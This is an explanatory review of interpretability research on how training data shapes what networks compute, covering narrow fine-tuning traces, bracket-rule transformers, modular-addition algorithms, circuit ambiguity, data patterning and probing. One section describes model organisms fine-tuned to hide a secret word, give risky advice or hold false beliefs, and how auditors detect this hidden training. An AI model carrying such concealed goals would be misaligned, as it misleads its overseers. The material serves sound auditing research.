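Li and Webb's results are roughly consistent with this figure. Their flip rate reached 100 per cent at 100,000 prompts. With 10,000 tokens, each token then plays role A in the example about ten times. The match may be a coincidence, since the tasks are very different and Li and Webb tried only a few sizes. But it suggests counting how often each value of a variable appears, not just the total number of examples.

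Jermyn also found that when one of 30,000 examples appeared five times, the network gave it its own direction, replacing one of the five features it would otherwise have represented. Weighting examples heavily might have a similar effect. If each red square in a reweighted set of shapes counts nine times as much as each red circle, the network might memorise the few red squares instead of learning what makes them square.

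### Traces of a narrow subject

Fine-tuning on a single subject also makes the data narrow, but here the narrowness can help an investigator. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms based on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had fine-tuned them to treat false facts as true, give risky advice, hide a secret word, or express a love of cats acquired through subliminal learning from lists of numbers.

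The researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference

δⱼ = mean(hⱼ fine-tuned − hⱼ original),

where hⱼ is a middle layer's activations at token j. They then used two methods to read δⱼ. One method converts it into a list of the tokens it most promotes. The other is steering, in which the researchers add a multiple of δⱼ to the model's activations while it writes. For the model that loved cats, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered that model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

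To avoid relying on their own judgement, they gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the broad subject, while higher grades required details such as the particular false facts.

| Information available to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
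|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts to the models | 39% | 1% |

So the differences usually revealed the subject and sometimes the details.

Minder and colleagues explain the trace as overfitting to what all the training documents share. If every document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by making words about baking more likely for every input. In the two-weight example, training adjusted the bias to suit a constant colour, which has the same effect on a small scale.

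To test this, Minder and colleagues took three models trained on false facts and replaced the component of their activations along δⱼ with the original model's values. All three models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, as they should if the explanation is correct. Two of them also got better at predicting unrelated text. The third got slightly worse at it, but replacing activations along other directions had about the same effect, so its result is little evidence about the trace.

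If the constant subject causes the trace, varying the subject should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 documents about the false facts with as many as 80,000 general ones. Even 4,000 general documents weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. But the models also learned the false facts less well, and for one of the three the drop was large. Fine-tuning on a broad range of conversations left little or no trace.

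Many researchers test their interpretability tools on narrowly fine-tuned models. This is a serious concern because a tool may succeed by detecting the constant subject of the training data, which would be missing if the model had learned the same behaviour during broad training.

### Different ways to train the same behaviour

Mixing in general data weakens both the trace and the behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether a weaker trace only reflects a weaker behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery*, which found that models trained on synthetic data were harder to interpret, avoided this problem by matching the strength of the behaviour. Each model was trained to treat false claims about baking as true, favour Italian food, or mention submarines when discussing the military. The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same behaviour showed it about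 equally often, nearly always to within six percentage points.

They compared seven training methods. Three fine-tuned a finished model, each on a different kind of data: example conversations, documents that implied the behaviour, or pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Three more did the same with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh inserted the behaviour into the model's original training on preferred answers, where less than 2.5 per cent of the roughly 378,000 pairs were relevant to it. This last method comes closest to how an unwanted behaviour might develop by accident.

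The researchers then tried four interpretability tools, including steering and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words). The results varied widely between training methods, and a method that made one behaviour easy to detect could make another hard to detect. The most consistent result was that models given the behaviour during their original training were among the hardest to interpret. These models scored lowest or nearly lowest for every behaviour with activation oracles and steering. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the baking facts, the only case the researchers checked.

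Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour substantially harder to identify in two, made it substantially easier in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' results, where mixing reliably weakened the trace. The conflict may arise partly because they let the behaviour weaken as they added general data. That can't fully explain it, because in two of their three models the trace faded with only a small loss of the false beliefs. The studies also used different tools and kinds of training data.

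Training a second model on the first one's answers had a larger effect. The researchers trained new models on conversations written by the model organisms, using a different original model to prevent subliminal learning. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3 per cent of the time in these new models, compared with 41.1 per cent in models trained directly. The researchers suggest that documents written to teach a behaviour have an unnatural style that leaves its own trace. A model trained on another model's ordinary answers would not pick up this style.

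These models had only about a billion parameters, and their behaviours were harmless and simple. Within these limits, the results suggest that a tool's success on one model organism is weak evidence of how well it would work on another with the same behaviour.

### The subject of the data and the computation

We can identify what a model's training data was about without understanding how the model works. The average difference δⱼ can reveal that a model learned about cakes. But δⱼ is averaged over thousands of unrelated texts, so it is the same for every input. It therefore can't explain why the model recommends 450 degrees when asked about oven temperature and a quarter of a cup when asked about vanilla. Explaining that would require describing how the model's activations depend on the question.

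Li and Webb also used an average difference, but they took it between prompts that differed only in their pattern, so it isolates one variable. Adding this difference to new prompts changed the answers predictably. This explains one step of the computation, but a full explanation would also have to cover how the network finds the pattern and applies it to new tokens.

An auditor checking a model for hidden training may only need to know the subject of that training, such as risky financial advice. But a developer who restricts the data to understand a network already knows its subject, and so would learn little from the traces that Minder and colleagues found. Those traces are evidence that narrow data can make its own subject obvious, but not that it makes a network's computation simpler.

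### Covering the combinations

Restricting the data may help most when few variables change but the examples cover their combinations densely. This might reconcile the conflicting findings, but it is an inference from several studies, none of which tested it directly.

The two conditions are related because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. Three variables with ten values each have 1,000 combinations, which a developer can easily generate in full, but ten such variables have 10 billion. Holding seven of the ten constant makes dense coverage practical, which may matter as much as lowering the limit on the dimension of the activations.

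Several results fit this account. The CoinRun researchers added levels without adding new kinds of object, and their networks became easier to interpret. Liao and colleagues varied one stretch of RNA across more than 300,000 exons and could explain most of what their network had learned. Nanda and colleagues varied only two numbers in their experiment on modular addition, and trained the network on 30 per cent of the combinations.

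Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) provide more direct support in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* In controlled experiments on image networks, they varied the amount of data, the variety of concepts and the share of combinations that appeared in training. Variety mattered more than the amount of data. As the training data covered more combinations, the networks developed additive representations, in which the activations for a red circle are roughly the sum of one vector for "red" and another for "circle". With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 vectors can then describe 100 combinations, which leaves a researcher much less to explain. The paper also proves that a network with this structure can generalise perfectly from a few combinations. So the training data may need to include enough combinations to produce the structure, but not all of them.

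Li and Webb's results with small vocabularies are the clearest evidence against the simple version of this account. With 50 tokens, there are about 11 million possible prompts, and the 2 million in the training set covered 18 per cent of them. With 10,000 tokens, the same number of prompts covered about one in 10 billion. Yet the network with the larger vocabulary was the one that had the symbolic mechanism as soon as it became accurate. The pattern and the four tokens were the variables in both cases, but each token had far more possible values with the larger vocabulary.

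Each variable should also have many values, and each value should appear often enough, and in enough different contexts, that learning the general rule is easier than memorising exceptions. So a developer who wants a network to name shapes would do better to draw them in 1,000 colours than in two, even if using only two would let the developer include every combination of colour, position and size.

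Controlled data isn't sufficient either, as Liao and colleagues' unexplained recurrent network and transformer show. Simply collecting more data doesn't seem to help. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well more than 1,900 people could interpret nine image networks. Each person saw nine pictures that strongly activated one of a network's units and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. When the examples were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Networks trained on 400 million pictures were no easier to interpret than those trained on about a million, and the most recent designs did slightly worse than one from almost a decade earlier.

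This counts against a simple version of the diversity hypothesis, in which more varied data always gives clearer features. It is weaker evidence against the dense coverage hypothesis, because a larger collection of web pictures also contains more kinds of object, style and setting, and so may not cover their combinations any more densely. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only single units, so they would have missed any improvement in features spread over several units. The networks trained on more pictures also had a different training task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

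A direct test would vary the number of variables and the number of examples separately. Researchers could generate pictures in which either three or six variables change, train the same architecture on 500 or 500,000 of them, and ask people to predict each network's answers after an intervention. Giving full credit to people who correctly predict that a network will follow a shortcut would avoid the problem with the CoinRun ratings. If the reconciliation is right, people should predict most accurately for the networks trained on three variables and 500,000 pictures, and the extra variables should reduce accuracy most when there are only 500 pictures.

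## When several computations fit the same data

Limiting the variables in the training data and covering their combinations densely may not determine what a network computes from them. In the two-weight example, any pair of weights with the right sum gave zero error when colour always matched shape. Holding more variables constant doesn't always settle which rule the network learns, because two rules can use the same input and differ only in what they compute from it.

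### Counting brackets or checking their order

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets. Two rules fit their training data perfectly. Equal-Count accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Nested also requires every closing bracket to come after the opening bracket it belongs to.

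A person can apply either rule by hand by keeping a running total that starts at 0, goes up by 1 for each opening bracket and goes down by 1 for each closing one. Equal-Count requires the total to end at 0. Nested also requires that it never falls below 0.

| String | Running total | Equal-Count | Nested | In training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | Accept | Accept | Yes |
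| (()))) | 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | Reject | Reject | Yes |
| (((()) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 | Reject | Reject | Yes |
|)(() | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | Accept | Reject | No |
| ))(( | −1, −2, −1, 0 | Accept | Reject | No |

The researchers left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested. At length 20, this excludes ten in every 11 of the 184,756 strings with equal numbers of each.

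The training set had 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets. Both rules accepted the same half of them and rejected the other half. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on these strings, varying the number of layers and attention heads, the weight decay, the initial weights and the order of the data. Every network was at least 99 per cent accurate on new strings of the same kinds.

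The researchers tested each network on 1,000 of the left-out strings to find out which rule it had learned, counting a rejection as correct. A network that uses Nested scores 100 per cent on this test, and one that uses Equal-Count scores 0. Of the 270 networks, 66 scored exactly 0, and 61 of those had a single layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90 per cent, but only three of them rejected every string. The rest scored in between, some very close to 0.

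Of the 30 single-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 accepted left-out strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They scored about 55 per cent, because about 55 per cent of the left-out strings begin with a closing bracket. This rule doesn't fit the training data, where it would wrongly accept half of the incorrect strings, so these networks must have relied on something else there. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on. Weight decay tends to remove unneeded mechanisms and, consistent with this explanation, every single-layer network trained with it used Equal-Count.

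In extreme cases, changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, also moved the score by more than 90 percentage points. Weight decay made one- and three-layer networks more likely to use Equal-Count, and two-layer networks more likely to use Nested. If weight decay favours simple solutions, which rule is simpler must depend on the network. Recurrent networks trained on the same task all scored above 60 per cent.

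Li and colleagues then tried to predict a network's rule from its activations on ordinary strings. In some attention heads, the attention from the end of the string separated positions where the running total was below 0 from the rest. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96 per cent rejected more than half of the left-out strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, since about a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings had none.

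The heads were a sign of the Nested rule but did not always help carry it out. The researchers flattened the attention, so that each head attended equally to all earlier tokens. As expected, networks with heads that always attended to the positions below 0 then got worse at rejecting the left-out strings. But most of the heads had attended to those positions only when the whole string ended below 0. Networks with these heads rejected more of the left-out strings after the flattening, so the heads had been interfering with the rule they predicted.

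On ordinary strings, flattening the attention lowered accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average. A researcher who tested only on those strings might have concluded that the heads hardly mattered. Li and colleagues could check the prediction from the heads because they had hundreds of networks and knew the competing rules. Researchers studying a large model are rarely in that position.

English questions present a similar ambiguity. A model can turn a statement into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both methods turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" But for "The dog that can swim will bark", moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" When language models are trained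 only on sentences where the methods agree, some learn the first method and others learn the second.

### Two ways to add around a circle

The bracket rules give different answers for some strings, so a test can tell them apart from the answers alone. But two networks can do modular addition in different ways and still get every possible sum right.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. They use the name "clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, because it adds angles as the hand of a clock does. The clock method has to multiply values from the two inputs. Some of their networks instead used a method they call the "pizza", which averages the two inputs' positions on a circle.

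A clock face shows how averaging can work. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, at 60 degrees, and doubling this angle gives 120 degrees, the position of their sum, 4. The sum 8 + 8 is also 4 on a clock. Its midpoint is 8 itself, at 240 degrees, and doubling gives 480 degrees, one full turn plus 120. The midpoints for both sums lie on the same line through the centre, as do those of all other pairs that add up to 4. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices.

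In symbols, the midpoint for the numbers a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The scores for a possible answer c are then

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The pizza method can double the angle using absolute values instead of multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value.

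The extra factor in the pizza score is a weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though one adds up to 8 and the other to 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but the factor can still fall to 0.03. The networks use several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent, while a clock network with three circles got every sum right.

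They used two measurements to tell the methods apart:

| Measurement | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the score's response to the two inputs | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Independence of the correct answer's score from a − b (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Averaging weights both inputs equally, so a small change to the representation of either number has the same effect on the score. With multiplication, the effect of changing one number depends on the other. The second measurement detects the extra factor in the pizza score, which depends on the difference between the inputs. Both results suggest that the network with constant attention used the pizza method and the one with ordinary attention used the clock method.

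Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these extremes, using the same training set. Networks switched from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. But these two methods accounted for only a minority of the networks. By the researchers' strict criterion, 34 per cent of single-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

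### A common algorithm for modular addition

In later work, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one general method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that you can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for instance, the number must be 10. In their account, each neuron responds when the answer is in a particular group of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. Each circle narrows down the answer, and together the circles leave only one possibility.

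Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one classified as a clock and the other as a pizza, and examined the inputs to the neurons in the layer after attention. In both networks, the inputs to each group of neurons with the same frequency formed a flat disc, with more than 99 per cent of the variance in two directions. Adding two points on a circle would produce such a disc.

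A third network, which received the representations of the two numbers side by side, produced a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. The torus spanned four directions, each with about a quarter of the variance. The disc and the torus both have an intrinsic dimension of 2, as expected for a task with two variables, but the architecture affected the surface's shape and linear dimension.

The number of frequencies a network uses also depends on its architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that most networks use only a few, and that this number grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. But a network with one hidden layer and a separate input for every number, rather than a learned representation of each, uses every possible frequency, which is 29 when the modulus is 59. They don't know why adding a layer or learned representations reduces the number.

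Their evidence for a shared method is strong for the first layer, where the same simple formula describes the neurons across many architectures and settings. The earlier distinction is still useful, because the two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared gave very different results on their measurements. The networks can therefore share a geometry in one layer but calculate the final scores differently. Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail an explanation needs. The detail matters for predicting which sums a network will get wrong after a researcher removes some of its circles.

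### Several explanations of one network

Even with a single network and a single behaviour, researchers may find more than one explanation that passes their tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the xor of two inputs, A and B. The network was small enough for them to search its possible circuits exhaustively. (A circuit is a part of a network that performs a task.)

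There are several ways to build xor from simpler operations. One is to check that A or B is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether A is 1 without B, or B is 1 without A. These methods always give the same answer but have different intermediate values. If both inputs are 1, for example, "A or B" and "A and B" are both true in the first method, while "A without B" and "B without A" are both false in the second.

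The researchers first ran each possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed xor perfectly. They then looked for logical operations that could describe what each neuron in a circuit did, and found an average of 535.8 complete descriptions per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate methods and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with activations from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the method predicted. They found 159 matches that passed this test perfectly, with some for each method.

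Many of the tens of thousands of explanations differ only in one connection or operation, so the total makes the problem look worse than it is. Two methods with different intermediate values both passed a causal test, which is more worrying because researchers usually treat such tests as the strictest evidence available.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one description. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They could not search the rest of that network, or any network close to the size of a language model.

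Very restricted data may contribute to the problem. An xor network receives only four different inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few cases that could distinguish two explanations. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations. This suggests that a task whose inputs are easy to cover completely can also leave the explanation less certain, although the study varied the number of operations, not the number of input variables.

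Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If a developer only wants to know whether colour affects an answer, two explanations that agree about colour are equally useful. If the explanations predict different results for some intervention or new input, the next step is to test the network on it.

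### Measuring how data changes a solution

When several solutions fit the data, a developer might change the data to make training more likely to produce one of them. Wang and Murfet's patterning method, which starts from a desired internal structure, is a way to calculate such a change. In the bracket task, it relies on a quantity called the local learning coefficient.

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights must be set for a solution to work. A trained network's weights lie in a region of nearby settings whose loss is within a small tolerance of the network's own. The coefficient is the number λ such that halving the tolerance divides the volume of this region by 2^λ, in the limit of very small tolerances.

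If a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the weight settings with loss within the tolerance form a disc whose area is proportional to the tolerance. Halving the tolerance halves the area, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can take any value in its range, and the region is a strip. Halving the tolerance divides the strip's width by √2, so λ is ½. The training data can change λ, because varying an input that used to be constant can turn a free weight into one that has to be set precisely.

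In Bayesian statistics, if two solutions have the same loss, the odds in favour of the one with the lower coefficient grow roughly as n^Δλ, where n is the number of examples and Δλ is the difference between the coefficients. With 200,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds would be about 450 to 1, ignoring smaller terms. But networks learn by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference. Wang and Murfet cite some evidence that the two tend to lead to similar solutions, but treat this as a hypothesis.

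The matrix χ has a row for each measure of structure and a column for each training example. Its entries, the susceptibilities, are how much the measure would change if the example counted slightly more. Wang and Murfet estimate them without retraining. They repeatedly make small random changes to a trained network's weights, in a way that keeps the loss low, and record how the loss on the example varies together with the measure of structure. For a desired change in structure dμ, the change in the data is

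dh = χ†dμ,

where χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ. Many different reweightings may produce the same predicted change, and the pseudoinverse selects the smallest, measured by the sum of squares.

Suppose a developer wants to raise one measure of structure by 1, using two examples with susceptibilities of 3 and 1. The developer could raise the weight of the first example by ⅓ or that of the second by 1. The pseudoinverse raises the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, which gives 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. Of all the weight changes that raise the measure by 1, these have the smallest sum of squares.

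### Strengthening or preventing the induction circuit

In their induction-circuit experiment, Wang and Murfet used a two-layer language model with 16 attention heads. Earlier research had found that one pattern in the susceptibility matrix linked the circuit to tokens in repeated text. In a medical abstract, for example, rare biological terms stood out from their second appearance onwards.

Following the equation, the researchers changed the weight of those tokens. They trained four models at each of four settings, multiplying the loss on the tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. The circuit hardly formed with a weight of 0, and it formed earlier with higher weights. Models trained with the ordinary weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three. As a side effect, removing these tokens from the loss altered the model's susceptibilities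 to numbers and to parts of words.

The result confirms the prediction, but the test is not demanding. Training is unlikely to produce a circuit that predicts repeated text if errors on repeated text don't count, and someone who already knew what the circuit does could have chosen similar tokens by hand.

### Selecting a bracket rule

The bracket task is harder because Wang and Murfet allowed themselves to add only strings on which both rules agree. Their matrix had two rows, one for the local learning coefficient of Nested solutions and one for that of Equal-Count solutions. To favour Nested, they wanted to lower the first coefficient and raise the second. If the two rows are equally long as vectors, the equation says to change the weight of each string in proportion to

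χ(Equal-Count) − χ(Nested),

the difference between its two susceptibilities. To favour Equal-Count, the sign is reversed.

The researchers estimated susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues trained, then compared the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count. Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested apart from two extra closing brackets at the end, as in (()()))). In "almost equal" strings, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and the running total is below 0 for at least as many steps as it is above, as in ))(()). Both rules reject these strings.

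Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each kind and used them to replace some of the incorrect strings in the training set. They trained 100 new networks on each version and tested them on the left-out strings, where 1 means that a network uses Nested and 0 means that it uses Equal-Count:

| Training data | Rule the change should favour | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Equal-Count | 0.004 |
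| More "almost equal" strings | Nested | 0.497 |

The first change worked for all 100 networks. They learned Equal-Count, even though some networks trained on the original data had used Nested and the added strings gave no direct evidence for either rule. The measured coefficients also changed as predicted, rising substantially in networks that used Nested and hardly at all in those that used Equal-Count.

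The second change moved the average in the intended direction, but not for the intended reason. The "almost equal" strings should have raised the coefficient of Equal-Count solutions. Instead, the coefficients fell in every kind of network, and fell most in those that used Nested. Nested therefore became relatively easier to implement, which had the same practical effect. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too large for the equation, which assumes infinitesimal ones. They had removed about two-thirds of the original incorrect strings to make room for the "almost equal" ones.

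The second result is weaker evidence for the method because there were only two rules to choose between, so a change to the training data had a good chance of favouring the intended rule even if it worked for the wrong reason. The effect was also smaller, perhaps because "almost equal" strings were already about seven times as common as "almost nested" ones among randomly generated strings, so adding more of them made less difference.

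### What patterning needs from trained networks

Wang and Murfet could calculate which strings to add only because they already had networks that used each rule. They had identified these by testing networks on the left-out strings. A developer with access to such strings could instead add some to the training set, labelled as incorrect, so that Equal-Count no longer fit the data. Patterning would be more useful if a developer could recognise an unwanted computation inside a network but couldn't collect or label the inputs that expose it. The experiments did not test that case.

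The measurements also require a lot of computation. For the induction experiment, they took about 500 times as much as training the model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, and suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities, but their experiments used only small models.

Susceptibilities measured in one architecture may not hold in another. Li and colleagues found that the same increase in weight decay favoured Nested in two-layer networks and Equal-Count in three-layer ones, so a dataset that selects a rule in one architecture could fail to do so in another. A developer who changed the architecture would need to train new networks, find out which rule each one uses, and measure the susceptibilities again.

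## Testing which variables the trained network uses

Researchers have to test a trained network to find out which variables it uses and how it responds to a variable that never changed in the training data. The training set shows only which variables the network could have learned to use. In the two-weight example, networks that responded differently to a new colour could fit the training data equally well.

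To test whether a trained network uses a variable, researchers can probe the activations for the variable, change the variable in the input, or change the activations directly. Probing gives the weakest evidence, and changing the activations can give the strongest.

### Probing the activations

A successful probe for colour doesn't show that later layers use that information. Suppose the last hidden layer has 512 neurons, and the network computes a score for each of ten shapes as a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. The scores then depend on at most ten directions, which leaves at least 502 dimensions with no effect on them. If colour changes the activations only in those dimensions, a probe can still recover it, because the probe has access to all 512.

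Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made a training set in which every sentence was in the past tense, so that tense could not help predict the answer. They did the same with singular subjects and with singular objects. For comparison, they trained networks on equally large sets in which the property varied. These were the probe results for one recurrent network, where guessing would score 50 per cent:

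| Property | Probe accuracy when the property varied in training | Probe accuracy when it was constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of the information about tense came from the numerical representations of words that the networks started with, which another model had learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random representations instead, probes for tense were only about 63 per cent accurate, again whether or not tense had varied. Tense still varied somewhat in the sets meant to hold it constant, because the program that selected the sentences agreed with the standard tense labels only 89 per cent of the time.

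In an artificial task that gave researchers full control over the data, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. Its presence was useless for the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, although they did the task equally well, so a small network may retain fewer irrelevant variables.

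Even a perfect probe result may not be due to training. Hermann and Lampinen recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. A researcher should therefore run the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture.

A failed probe can be more informative, but a simple probe may miss information that later layers could extract. For instance, if two neurons hold A and B, a linear probe can't recover A xor B from them, but a later layer with nonlinear units could compute it.

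### Changing the input

If repainting a grey circle red changes the output, the output depends on colour, at least for that picture. A researcher should compare the network's scores as well as its final answers, because a new colour can shift a score without changing the answer, as it did in the two-weight example.

Changing only one variable is hard. Repainting a circle also changes its brightness, so the researcher needs a control, such as a grey circle of the same brightness. In the splicing study, the double mutant that restored the stem with different nucleotides was a control of this kind.

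If changing the colours in a picture doesn't change the output, the network may still use colour in other pictures, perhaps only for certain colours or on dark backgrounds. Changing the input also doesn't show how the network computes its answer. The clock and pizza networks, for example, could give the same answer to every sum even though they compute it differently.

### Changing the activations

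An intervention on the activations can test a step inside the computation. Consider again the network in which one hidden neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₂, and the output is the first minus the second. Here x₁ is the shape and x₂ is the colour. For a square with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the tests give:

| Test | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 1 | 1 |
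| Change the input colour to −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Change only the second neuron to −1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

A probe recovers colour perfectly from the second neuron. Changing the colour in the input doesn't affect the output, but changing only the second neuron does. Together, these results suggest that the network represents colour and then cancels its effect on the output.

A researcher who ran only the last test might have concluded that the network uses colour to name shapes. That test also put the network in a state that no picture produces, since the first neuron is never 2 when the second is −1. An intervention is more convincing if the researcher replaces every activation that carries the variable with the value that activation has for a real input, and the output changes as it does for that input.

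An intervention with no effect isn't conclusive either, because another part of the network may do the same job. After researchers removed the saw feature from the CoinRun network, the edited network still avoided more saws than the original network did when it couldn't see them.

### Face recognition by shape or texture

*Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) examines whether people and networks rely on the same features of a face. In photographs, many features vary together in unknown ways, so the researchers used a face generator, built from 3D scans of 357 faces, that controls shape and texture (the colouring of the surface) separately.

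The researchers generated 2,004 identities, including four colleagues of the experiment's participants. They varied age, expression, viewing angle and lighting, which gave 3,408,804 pictures, and rendered them all twice with slightly different versions of the generator. They used 80 per cent of the pictures to train five networks, which had the same design for processing pictures but different training goals.

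Fourteen people then compared randomly generated faces with the four colleagues from memory. Each time, they saw six faces, chose the one most like a particular colleague and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. Each person did this 1,800 times per colleague. The researchers gave the same faces to the networks and fitted a linear model to predict each person's ratings from the activations in one layer. They tested the model on ratings not used for fitting.

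They also tried to predict the ratings directly from the generator's settings. The shape settings predicted them, but the texture settings could not. The table compares each network with the shape settings, where a probability near 0.5 means that the two predicted the ratings about equally well:

| Network's training goal | Estimated probability that it predicted ratings better than the shape settings |
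|---|---|
| Represent pictures of the same person similarly | 0 |
| Name the person | 0 |
| Name the person, age, sex, expression and other variables | 0 |
| Reproduce the picture | 0.65 |
| Reproduce the face as seen from the front | 0.75 |

The better a network predicted the ratings, the more its predictions overlapped with those from the shape settings on the same trials. Adding the shape settings to the activations of either of the two best networks did not improve predictions of the ratings. This is good evidence that those activations contained the shape information that people used.

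But a standard statistical method that compressed the pixels into 512 numbers predicted nearly as accurately as the best networks. The methods differed more clearly in an out-of-distribution test, in which twelve other people tried to identify the colleagues from faces that the researchers had turned by 30 degrees, aged to 80 or changed to the opposite sex. The pixel method matched their answers poorly when the faces were turned, though it did slightly better than any network on the aged faces. Of the five networks, the one trained to reproduce faces from the front came closest to people's answers.

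The study provides less evidence about what the networks themselves relied on. Daube and colleagues fitted their linear models to human ratings, so the models worked like probes. Their attempt to get predictions from the networks without fitting failed, which they attribute partly to differences in how individual people remember a face. The networks that reproduced pictures must also have represented some texture, but a linear model fitted to ratings that depended on shape would not need to use it. The researchers could have tested whether the naming network relied on texture by changing only the texture and checking whether the network still named the same person.

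### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Medical researchers usually have to work with whatever images hospitals have collected. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt networks of this kind to find out what they had learned.

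The published networks had learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. The researchers call this near worst-case confounding, because any consistent difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Reweighting can't fix this, since there are no positive pictures from the negative source to give more weight to. The researchers assembled a similar dataset and a better-matched one, in which both kinds of picture came from the same region of Spain:

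| Dataset | Positive X-rays | Negative X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to published ones | 408, from publications and websites | 112,120, from one US hospital |
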